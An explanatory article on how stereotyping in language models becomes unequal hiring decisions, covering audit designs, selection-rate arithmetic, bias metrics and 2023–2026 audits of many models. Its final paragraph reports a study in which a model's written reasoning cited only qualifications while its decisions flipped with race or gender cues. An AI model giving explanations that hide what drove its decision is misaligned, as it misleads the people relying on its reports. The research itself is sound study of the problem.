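# From stereotyped text to unequal decisions in language-model agents

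## Two kinds of harm, and how a model's output becomes a decision

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. People now use such models to answer questions, summarise documents, grade essays and sort job applications. The text reflects the habits of the people who wrote it, including their stereotypes, and models learn these too. It is less clear whether a model that writes about a group in stereotypes also gives members of that group fewer jobs, loans or treatments when people use it to make decisions.

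The vocabulary for this question dates from 2017, when Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented a conference paper called *The Problem With Bias*. That year Crawford also distinguished two kinds of harm in the opening keynote at the largest machine-learning conference. An allocative (or "allocational") harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a resource or opportunity from a group. Crawford's example, according to Gizmodo, was a bank whose software repeatedly rejects women's mortgage applications. A representational harm lies in how a system depicts a group, for instance by stereotyping, demeaning or erasing it. Crawford described systems that "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not anyone loses a resource. In a 2018 Microsoft Research podcast, Crawford gave the example of an image search for "CEO" that returned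 rows of white men in suits, in which the first woman was often CEO Barbie.

Crawford called representational harm diffuse because nobody loses a job on the day that page of pictures loads. A comparison table from the keynote, reproduced in the online chapter *bias i*, describes allocative harms as immediate, discrete and easy to quantify, and representational ones as long-term and difficult to formalise. An auditor can count refused mortgages because each has a date and an applicant, whereas a depiction affects attitudes over years and through many readers. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) gives an example of representational harm without allocative harm, in which an algorithm labels someone a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant gets the money but may come away with a worse and mistaken opinion of themselves. A researcher would need surveys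 or psychological scales to detect that change, and the effect on any one person may be too small to notice even where the effect on a whole group is large.

Crawford also connected the two harms, saying that representation is at the root of allocative harm, according to notes on the keynote from the publisher Packt. Her example was a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for Black-sounding names brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. An employer who looks up an applicant might see the advertisement and think worse of the person. The link from the advertisement to a lost job was an argument about what employers might do.

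### What researchers measured

That gap between argument and measurement was common. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) sorted 146 papers on bias in language technology by the harm each gave as its motive, and again by the harm its technique measured or tried to reduce. Thirty papers cited allocative harm as a motive, but only four had a technique that addressed it. Fifty cited stereotyping as a motive, and 58 had a technique that addressed it. About 16% of the papers named both an immediate representational harm and a more distant allocative one. Where the immediate harm was stereotyping, the distant one was usually an imagined effect on résumé filtering. Papers on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words in a program) were especially likely to make this link, because embeddings feed into other systems and an author could assume that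 the bias would carry over to those systems.

According to Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, the four exceptions all studied gender bias in predicting a person's occupation from text, which differs from deciding whom to hire, and several later papers have the same weakness. *Fairness in representation* (2019) takes a theoretical approach. It formalises two notions of stereotyping, shows how they lead to allocative harms later in a machine-learning pipeline, and tests its remedies on synthetic data.

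Blodgett and colleagues wanted researchers to treat representational harm as wrong in its own right, since language helps to keep social hierarchies in place. They did not conclude that everyone should switch to measuring jobs and loans. On their view, a paper that justifies its study of stereotypes by pointing to a résumé filter understates the harm it measured and also claims a harm in hiring without measuring it.

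A standing objection to this scheme is that the categories overlap and leave things out. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of AI ethics measures, counts 198 measures of allocative harm and 104 of representational harm, but many of them fit several types at once. A difference in error rates between groups can count as either, or as a quality-of-service harm, meaning that a system works less well for some people. Blodgett and colleagues classified differences in performance as representational harm, while Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, list quality of service separately. Representational harm also has several types. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, found four in image-tagging systems alone, with no one-to-one match between types of harm and ways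 of measuring them. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) attributes invalid measuring instruments to loose definitions.

The objection is fair, and it limits what researchers can prove with a single number. They can still study whether one harm leads to the other, because they can observe how a system describes people separately from what those people receive.

### One résumé, four uses

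Suppose a woman applies for a job as an office manager, and a model associates first names like hers with junior clerical work. How much this association harms her depends on where the employer uses the model in the hiring process.

In the mildest case, a recruiter pastes a woman's résumé into a chat window and asks for an opinion. The model describes her as dependable support staff. Only the recruiter reads the answer, and the résumé, open on the same screen, shows that she ran a department for six years. The recruiter doesn't have to follow the answer and may never ask again.

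Now the employer has the model rate every applicant out of 100, and she receives 71 where the same résumé under another name would have received 74. The recruiter no longer sees the wording that might have made them suspicious, and has little to dispute in a bare number. The score is still only advice, but such advice influences people's decisions. Cyberey and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on a model's predictions when the domain was unfamiliar and the task looked objective, and others in which algorithmic risk scores changed human decisions and widened racial disparities.

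*bias i* recounts a court case that shows how much an advisory score can influence a decision. A Wisconsin judge, James Babler, sentenced a defendant to two years in prison after seeing a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. At an appeal hearing, the program's designer testified that it was not meant for sentencing. Babler cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence without the score. The correction depended on a hearing, a witness and a judge willing to acknowledge the score's influence, and a job applicant seldom has any of these.

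To make a shortlist, the software ranks the applicants and forwards the top ten. Scoring an applicant three points too low makes no difference if she still comes fourth, but she loses the interview if it moves her from tenth place to eleventh. The recruiter could have spotted the mistake from her résumé but never opens it. Cyberey and colleagues distinguish decisions from predictions by this limit on places, and they warn that an average gap in scores can miss the gap in who is selected.

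Last, the employer sets a cut-off and lets the system send the rejections. Nobody at the company reads the output. The applicant gets an email that contains neither her score nor any sign that her name affected it, so she has nothing to contest. Repetition matters most here because human recruiters differ, and an applicant whom one of them undervalues can try the next. If many employers buy the same model, she meets the same judgement at each of them. Crawford made a similar point about search engines in the Microsoft Research interview, saying that a discriminatory result can reach a billion people or more in a day.

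### The four links

For a stereotype in a model's text to end in an unequal decision, four things have to be true.

1. The model holds an association between a group and some trait, role or status.
2. The association changes the model's judgement of an individual.
3. The judgement changes who is selected.
4. Nothing later corrects the selection.

Most well-known tests of stereotyping concern the first link. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and records whether a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyping one. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated way to complete a passage. On both tests, an unbiased model would rate the stereotype as more probable half the time. The three models tested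 in *CrowS-Pairs*, all from 2018 and 2019, did so in 60% to 67% of pairs. Such pairs are short and stand alone, and *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that they therefore capture little of the bias that depends on context.

Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *BBQ*, come closer to the second link. They describe two people from different groups, ask which of them has a stereotyped trait, and check whether the model answers "unknown" when the text does not give the answer and answers correctly when it does. A model that picks the 78-year-old as the forgetful one, without evidence, has applied a stereotype to a particular person. But nobody in a BBQ question gains or loses anything from the answer. Parrish and colleagues also caution that bias in a model's internal representations does not by itself show that its outputs will be biased. Even an association that does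 appear in the text may not affect the decision.

An association is not always harmful. Chien and Danks point out that a model that links less education with lower creditworthiness may describe the economy accurately, and that removing the link could lead a lender to approve people for loans without the support they need.

Real harm can also occur without this chain. An employer's system might reject more applicants from one group because it misreads foreign diplomas, without relying on any stereotype. Unequal decisions alone therefore do not establish the first two links. A bad score on a stereotype test likewise leaves the last two unproven.

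### Counting decisions

Social scientists used correspondence audits to detect unequal decisions long before language models existed. In these audits, researchers submit applications that are identical except for a cue to group membership, usually a name, and compare the outcomes. Researchers cannot determine from ordinary employment statistics whether employers discriminate, because employers see things about applicants that researchers do not. Assigning names at random solves this problem.

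Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They took distinctively white and distinctively Black first names from Massachusetts birth records, and asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and one of each pair had a Black-sounding name. Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black names. This difference was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience. Better credentials raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that could be due to chance.

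The study has limits, most of which also apply to audits of language models. It measured callbacks rather than hiring. It used names to suggest race without stating it, and the results may not hold for Black applicants with less distinctive names.

Audits of models use the same design and usually report one or more of three measures. In the invented example below, a model reads each of ten résumés twice, once under name A and once under name B.

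| Résumé | Under name A | Under name B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | invite | invite |
| 2 | invite | invite |
| 3 | invite | invite |
| 4 | invite | reject |
| 5 | invite | reject |
| 6 | invite | reject |
| 7 | reject | invite |
| 8 | reject | reject |
| 9 | reject | reject |
| 10 | reject | reject |

Across the ten résumés, name A receives six invitations and name B receives four. The decision gap is the difference between the two rates of favourable decisions, which is 60% minus 40%, or 20 percentage points. The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, which gives 40/60, or about 0.67. The flip rate is the share of cases in which changing only the name changes the decision. It is 40% here, because résumés 4, 5, 6 and 7 flip. The flip rate exceeds the decision gap because résumé 7 flips in favour of name B, cancelling one of the three flips in favour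 of name A. A model could flip half its decisions and have no decision gap if equal numbers of flips favoured each name.

A flip rate is hard to measure in human employers, who would notice the same résumé arriving twice under two names. The nearest equivalent in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study compares callbacks within each job advertisement. They found that 8.4% of employers favoured the white applicants, 3.5% favoured the Black applicants, and the rest treated them alike, mostly by calling none of them.

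The choice between gap and ratio matters when few people are selected. Bertrand and Mullainathan's decision gap is only 3.2 points, but their impact ratio is 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The National Law Review reported that in July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, planned to rescind its part of the guidelines, with a final rule projected for November and effect from January 2027. The plan would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins described the EEOC's agenda as a statement of intent that changed no existing law.

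A much larger audit shows that the rule can miss discrimination. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest American companies. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the contact rate for Black names. The impact ratio was therefore about 0.92, well above the warning line. Yet the researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected at most 5% of those identifications to be false. The worst fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

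Kline and colleagues think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between firms, because contact gaps varied little between the outside vendors whose systems ran the companies' hiring websites. The average contact gap between men and women was close to zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, with a standard deviation between companies of 2.7 points.

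## How small differences in scores become differences in who is selected

Each score is a prediction about one applicant, and the scores are used to fill a limited number of places on a shortlist. The simplest rule for doing this is top-k selection, in which the software scores all n applicants, sorts them from highest to lowest, and shortlists the first k. Only the order matters, so adding five points to every score does not change who is selected.

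When two groups have different average scores, the number of people who lose a place as a result depends on how many places there are and how spread out the scores are. Two invented pools of applicants illustrate this.

### A two-point difference

Suppose 20,000 people apply to a large employer, half from group A and half from group B. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of the group score within 10 points of its average. Group A averages 71 and group B averages 69, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations that a recruiter reading scores one at a time would hardly notice.

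The impact ratio is group B's selection rate divided by group A's. Both rates depend on the cut-off score, which is set so that the right number of people score above it. Each group's selection rate is the share of a normal distribution that lies above the cut-off, measured in standard deviations from that group's average.

With 10,000 places, the cut-off is 70. That is 0.1 standard deviations below group A's average and 0.1 above group B's, so 54% of A and 46% of B are selected, and B's selection rate is 0.85 times A's. With 2,000 places, the cut-off rises to 82.9, which is 1.19 standard deviations above A's average and 1.39 above B's, and 11.7% of A and 8.3% of B are selected. With 200 places, the cut-off is 2.24 standard deviations above A's average and 2.44 above B's, and 1.26% of A and 0.74% of B are selected.

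| Places | Cut-off | Selected from A | Selected from B | Decision gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 70.0 | 5,398 | 4,602 | 8.0 | 0.85 |
| 2,000 | 82.9 | 1,174 | 826 | 3.5 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 93.4 | 126 | 74 | 0.5 | 0.59 |

The scores are identical in all three rows. The ratio falls because people from group B become scarcer relative to group A at higher scores. At 70 points the groups are equally common, but at 93.4 there are only about 63 people from group B for every 100 from group A. The decision gap also shrinks, because very few people from either group are selected. An employer with these scores would satisfy the four-fifths rule if it selected half the applicants, but not if it selected fewer than about a third.

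The same relationship holds outside AI. *Decision Aids for Addressing the Validity-Adverse Impact Trade-Off*, a chapter on personnel selection, derives it from the normal distribution and builds on tables that Sackett and Wilk published in 1994.

### No difference on average

Suppose instead that both groups average 70, but the standard deviation is 12 for group A's scores and 10 for group B's. With 200 places, the cut-off is about 96, which is 2.16 standard deviations above the average for A and 2.60 for B. In group A, 1.53% of applicants score above the cut-off, compared with 0.47% in group B, so A gets 153 places and B gets 47. The impact ratio is 0.31, far worse than in the first pool. It would be 0.66 with 2,000 places and exactly 1 with 10,000. If the employer took 90% of applicants, group A would do slightly worse than group B, because it also has more of the very low scores.

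*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) shows how unequal selection can arise without prejudice. In its model, two groups have the same distribution of ability, and the employer sees each person's ability plus a random error. The error is larger for one group, perhaps because the employer has less experience of judging its members. An employer who takes the highest estimates will under-select the group it measures more precisely when fewer than half of all candidates are selected. Some of the top scores in the other group are partly due to luck, so requiring equal selection rates raises the average quality of the people chosen. But the result depends on the kind of error. A language model that gave middling scores to people whose qualifications it didn't recognise would narrow the spread of their scores, and so keep them out of the top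 places.

This matters for at least one law, New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Under the Rules of the City of New York, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, the auditor of a tool that selects candidates compares selection rates. For a tool that only scores them, the auditor compares each group's "scoring rate", which AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines as the rate at which its members score above the sample's median. This in effect assumes that half the applicants are selected. The results for the two pools above would be 0.85 and 1.00, however the employer used the scores.

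Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, objected to the median test for this reason. They work at an auditing firm, Holistic AI, and so have an interest in how audits are done. Their data came from a recruitment company that had scored 77,460 candidates with ten machine-learning models and used a cut-off of 50 out of 100. Checking each model for gender and for ethnicity gave 20 cases. In four of them, some group's impact ratio was above 0.8 at the median and below it at the company's cut-off, or the reverse. The median test missed a problem in three of those cases and raised a false alarm in the fourth. In one of the missed cases, the impact ratio for candidates of two or more ethnicities was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. Filippi and colleagues prefer to test the employer's actual cut-off when it is known, and suggest averaging the impact ratio over all possible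 cut-offs when it isn't.

### Do common bias measures predict who is selected?

Cyberey and colleagues studied the same question in language models. They gave two tasks to ten openly available models, ranging from TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) to Llama 3 (70 billion).

In the first, a model read a résumé and answered whether the candidate was a good fit for one of four jobs: software engineer, HR specialist, financial analyst or retail worker. The candidate's score was the probability the model gave to "Yes" rather than "No". GPT-3.5 had written six résumés for each job, with high, medium or low chances of success, and the researchers added names that suggested a gender and one of four ethnic groups. Each simulated pool held eight candidates, one from each combination of gender and ethnicity, and the researchers selected the one to five with the highest scores. They ran 1,800 rounds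 and compared every group with white men.

The second task was grading English essays on a scale from 1 to 5. The writers were first-language English speakers and students from ten Asian countries and territories, and each pool had ten essays.

Two quantities described what happened to the candidates:

- The demographic parity gap is ΔDP(A, B) = φ(A, k) − φ(B, k), where φ(A, k) is the proportion of group A's candidates who get one of the k places. It is the decision gap under another name.
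- The equal opportunity gap is ΔEO(A, B) = ψ(A, k) − ψ(B, k), where ψ counts only qualified candidates. For résumés these were the ones written to have a high chance, and for essays those that human raters had placed in the upper half.

The researchers then asked how well various bias measures, calculated from the scores, predicted these gaps. The most familiar is the average gap, δ(A, B) = (mean score of A) − (mean score of B). Two others, Jensen–Shannon divergence and earth mover's distance, measure how far apart the two groups' score distributions are, but not which group is ahead. The researchers proposed the rank-biserial correlation, which compares every candidate in A with every candidate in B. It is defined as RB(A, B) = f − u, where f is the share of pairs in which the model scores the candidate from A higher and u is the share in which it scores the candidate from B higher. It ranges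 from −1 to 1.

The table gives the correlation between each measure and the gaps in selection. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

| Measure | Résumés, ΔDP | Résumés, ΔEO | Essays, ΔDP | Essays, ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
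| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

For essays, the average gap predicted the demographic parity gap nearly as well as the rank-biserial correlation did. It was almost useless for résumés, where its predictive performance stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 no matter how many of the five places the researchers filled.

Cyberey and colleagues think the shape of the scores may explain the contrast. Essay scores were fairly symmetrical, but résumé scores were strongly skewed, with most candidates bunched at the high end and a long tail of very low scores. The few low scores strongly affect the average, while selection depends on tiny differences among the candidates at the top.

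In an invented example, group A's four candidates score 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.30, and group B's four score 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.33. Both groups average 0.81, so the average gap is zero, yet a shortlist of the top three contains only group A candidates. The rank-biserial correlation (RB) does show a difference. There are 16 ways to pair a candidate from each group, and group A's candidate scores higher in 12 and lower in 4, so RB is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5.

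### Choosing the fairer model

An employer or auditor may use a bias measure to choose between models. Cyberey and colleagues ranked their ten models from least to most biased by each measure and compared the rankings with one based on the actual gaps in selection. In résumé screening, the average gap and the two distribution measures often ranked more biased models as fairer. The rank-biserial ranking came much closer to the true order. The errors also differed between groups. Every measure except rank-biserial understated the harm to white women, and the average gap overstated the harm to Hispanic men.

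Small differences in scores can change who is selected partly because a shortlist depends only on how the candidates rank. Dividing all of a model's scores by ten would make the average gap ten times smaller but leave the shortlist unchanged. If a model gives every applicant almost the same score but always scores white men slightly higher, its averages will look fair, yet white men can still get every place. In the experiment, many groups had an average score gap close to zero, and some of these had larger gaps in selection than groups with an obvious average gap.

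Rankings of models may be fragile for other reasons too. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), an audit of five models on simulated applications, found that no model had the smallest differences on every measure. The order of the models depended on whether the researchers measured gaps in estimated salary, ranks or job titles.

Cyberey and colleagues' findings are limited by the models tested, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are mostly small. Real applicants also don't arrive in pools of eight with exactly one person from each group. The rank-biserial correlation succeeds partly because it is calculated from the same rankings that determine who is selected.

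The rank-biserial correlation can also miss differences in who is selected, because it summarises the whole ranking and selection takes only the top. In the second invented pool above, where the groups had equal averages and unequal spreads, a random member of group A outscores a random member of group B exactly half the time, so the correlation is zero, although group B gets only 47 of the 200 places. In the first pool, the correlation is about 0.11 for all three numbers of places, while the impact ratio drops from 0.85 to 0.59. An employer who knows how many people it will take can avoid the problem by running the selection and counting how many people from each group are selected.

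Whether bias changes the decision about a single applicant also depends on how close the applicant is to the cut-off. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares two ways to flag a biased decision. An earlier version of its method measured what fraction of the explanation for a score came from protected features, which does not account for how close the applicant is to the cut-off. The later version measures how many points those features added or took away. The paper tests how well each measure identifies decisions that would change if the protected features were set to a privileged baseline. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the earlier measure scored 0.265 and the later one scored 0.963.

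### Newer models and chance

More recent models can have very small average gaps and still produce unstable shortlists. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 100 jobs in Singapore. For each job they made 41 versions of one résumé, which differed only in an added section of languages, hobbies and activities that suggested an ethnicity and a gender. Because the qualifications were the same, all 41 should have tied for the top score. When the models gave scores without explanations, a résumé from a given group reached the top score in about 30% of jobs on average. This rate differed by about six percentage points between the best and worst groups.

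Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, measured how much of this instability is unrelated to the group. They had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 real CVs for 11 jobs, in pools of 41 to 65, and looked at the top five. Then they added one line to a CV, either a name or a statement of gender, ethnicity or origin, and scored it again. Average scores differed between groups by at most about a third of a point out of 100, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet the added line removed between 24.5% and 50% of the original top five from GPT-6 Luna's shortlist, depending on the group and the type of cue, and between 3.7% and 14.8% from GPT-6.1 Sol's.

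Most of the turnover in those figures came from chance rather than discrimination. Rescoring the unchanged CVs replaced 29.6% of GPT-6 Luna's shortlist and 18.3% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Both models gave coarse scores, so candidates often tied at the cut-off and small fluctuations decided between them. Ul Haq and colleagues add that noise on this scale could conceal a real bias. A third model in the study, JEV, returns probabilities without writing text. Its results were nearly the same from run to run, so the researchers could detect group differences in scores of up to 0.37 points.

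An applicant who drops out of the top five by chance still loses an interview. Such losses become an allocative harm to a group only if its members drop out more often than other applicants. Researchers need both repeated runs and a comparison between groups to establish that difference.

### When a difference in scores changes nothing

A large difference in scores can also leave the decision unchanged. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) varied the qualifications on a résumé for a backend software engineer. The model MiniMax-M3 gave the original an average of 72.0 out of 100 over 20 runs. Removing three required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, and adding three preferred ones raised it to 81.2. When asked to answer only "shortlist" or "reject", the same model shortlisted every version every time.

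The experiment varied applicants' qualifications, not their group, but the same reasoning applies to group differences. If a name had lowered someone's score by 12 points under this rule, they would still have reached the next stage. Roy and colleagues calculated that the model's yes-or-no answers corresponded best to a cut-off of 53, and all three averages lie above it. The rule protects applicants only while both groups stay on the same side of the cut-off and there is room for everyone who gets a yes. An employer with 400 approved applicants and ten interviews has to rank them, and may go back to using the scores. Another drawback is that the rule treated a candidate who lacked three requirements like one who met them all.

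Human readers can also keep a difference in scores from affecting who is selected. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions in which two models scored the same applicants. One model placed underrepresented minority applicants and first-generation students about half a decile higher than the other did. Showing readers the more favourable score had no detectable effect on any group's chance of admission.

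## Controlled audits of hiring decisions

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a correspondence audit on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

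The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, called back applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. (Two of the nine results were weak enough to lose significance once the researchers allowed for the number of models they had tested.)

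The gender results followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models with gender results, ten favoured women and two showed no gap. The table covers half of the models. Positive numbers mean a model favoured White or male names, and negative numbers mean it favoured Black or female names.

| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
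| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether a gap could be due to chance. The test ignores pairs in which both applicants got the same answer. If names had no systematic effect, the remaining pairs would split about evenly. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, and the White applicant got the callback in 953 of them. The test statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b and c are the numbers of pairs favoring each group. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The value is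 about 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 0.6 for GPT-5.4-mini, whose differing pairs split 871 to 904.

GPT-5.4-mini's decision gap is close to zero, but it still gave different answers within 1,775 pairs of identical applicants. Its flip rate is 7.4%, higher than GPT-3.5-turbo's 5.8%. Some of the flips may be noise, because the researchers used the setting that makes a model's answers most repeatable, but even that setting doesn't guarantee the same answer every time.

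Most of the gaps are also small under the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which called back only about 25% of applicants. At that rate, a gap of 5.80 points gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79, just below the rule's 0.80 threshold.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from post-training, the further training that teaches a text-predicting model to behave as people want. In their explanation, GPT-3.5-turbo still reproduced the preferences in its training text, later post-training overcorrected, and the newest methods are approaching neutrality. They did not test this, which would require auditing the same model before and after post-training. Their best evidence is that the race gap went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14 across a series of three OpenAI models. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, doesn't fit the explanation because it favours Black names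 by more than most of the older models do. Size may also matter. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap, while the much bigger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had none.

Two other audits from 2026 found no overall gap in recent models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications that differed only in the name. Callback rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points, within the margin of error, though the hiring test used only 12 basic résumés. Roy and colleagues compared Indian surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with constitutional protection, with other Indian surnames. Across four open models, they found no significant effect on scores or shortlisting. Changing the surname could still change an individual score substantially. One model gave the same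 résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and in some of them the other group scored higher.

### Earlier audits and the same old model

Gao and colleagues have only one model from 2023 as the starting point for a reversal. Other researchers also audited versions of GPT-3.5 and got different results.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a language model score about 361,000 invented résumés out of 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. Compared with white men who had similar qualifications, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 points higher, and Black men 0.30 points lower. Even these small differences could change who is hired near a cut-off. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would get a job. Black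 women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired than similar white men, white women 1.4 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

The difference between all Black applicants and all white applicants was only 0.07 points, because the higher scores of Black women nearly cancelled the lower scores of Black men. An audit that compared applicants only by race would have missed most of this pattern. Gao and colleagues report race and gender separately, so their results could hide a similar one. According to Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, the 2025 journal version of An and colleagues' study found the same penalty for Black men in models newer than GPT-3.5, including GPT-4o.

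Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used résumés and video interviews from 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing the names and pronouns throughout the résumé and interview transcript. Eight models then gave each version a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The differences in GPT-3.5's ratings were about average.

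Gaebler and colleagues tested whether the model was responding to the district, which is racially diverse, by replacing its name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia. The results were similar. The gaps also persisted when they told GPT-3.5 to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines.

Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite for race in their 2024 audit *The Silicon Ceiling*. According to Tan and colleagues, the audit showed systematic race and gender biases in how GPT-3.5 assessed résumés, and Vohra and Ravikiran list it among the audits that found penalties for minority applicants. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two résumé audits of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive race and gender bias, while the other found no race or gender bias but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

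Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found bias in both directions in a single study. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises their results from 750,000 prompts as showing a preference for White female-sounding names. Vohra and Ravikiran add that some groups did well when a model chose between candidates but badly when it set salaries one person at a time.

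| Audit | Task | Models | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Score résumés | GPT-3.5 | Against minority applicants |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Choose a candidate, suggest a salary | GPT-3.5 among others | Mixed, with White women's names favoured overall |
| An and colleagues | Score résumés out of 100 | GPT-3.5 | For women, against Black men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate applicants from 1 to 5 | Eight, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | For women and minority applicants |
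| Gao and colleagues | Call back, yes or no | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | For White and male names in GPT-3.5-turbo, then no gap or the reverse |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Shortlist, yes or no | Five current in 2026 | None |

The audits differ in their jobs, résumés and names, and in whether they asked for a score or a decision, which can itself change the result. GPT-3.5's bias therefore had no fixed direction. Gao and colleagues' finding that every later model behaved differently from GPT-3.5-turbo is more secure, because they compared the models under identical conditions on the same 24,024 pairs.

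### Adding a real company to the prompt

An employer might try to remove a gap by telling the model to ignore race and gender. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this works in simple tests. They gave models real IT résumés with the names changed and added one of four anti-bias instructions, which reduced the gaps in interview rates almost to zero.

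The researchers then made the task more realistic while keeping the anti-bias instructions. In some tests they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In others they told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared. With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from about 2 points to 11, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every gap favoured Black applicants over White ones or women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller.

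Meta's page includes phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have prompted the preference. Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

The effects were hard to predict. When the commercial models had to reason step by step before answering, the gap from Meta's details disappeared, but it returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. Karvonen and Marks also examined the written reasoning for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic cue changed. The reasoning contained ordinary remarks about qualifications and never mentioned race or gender.

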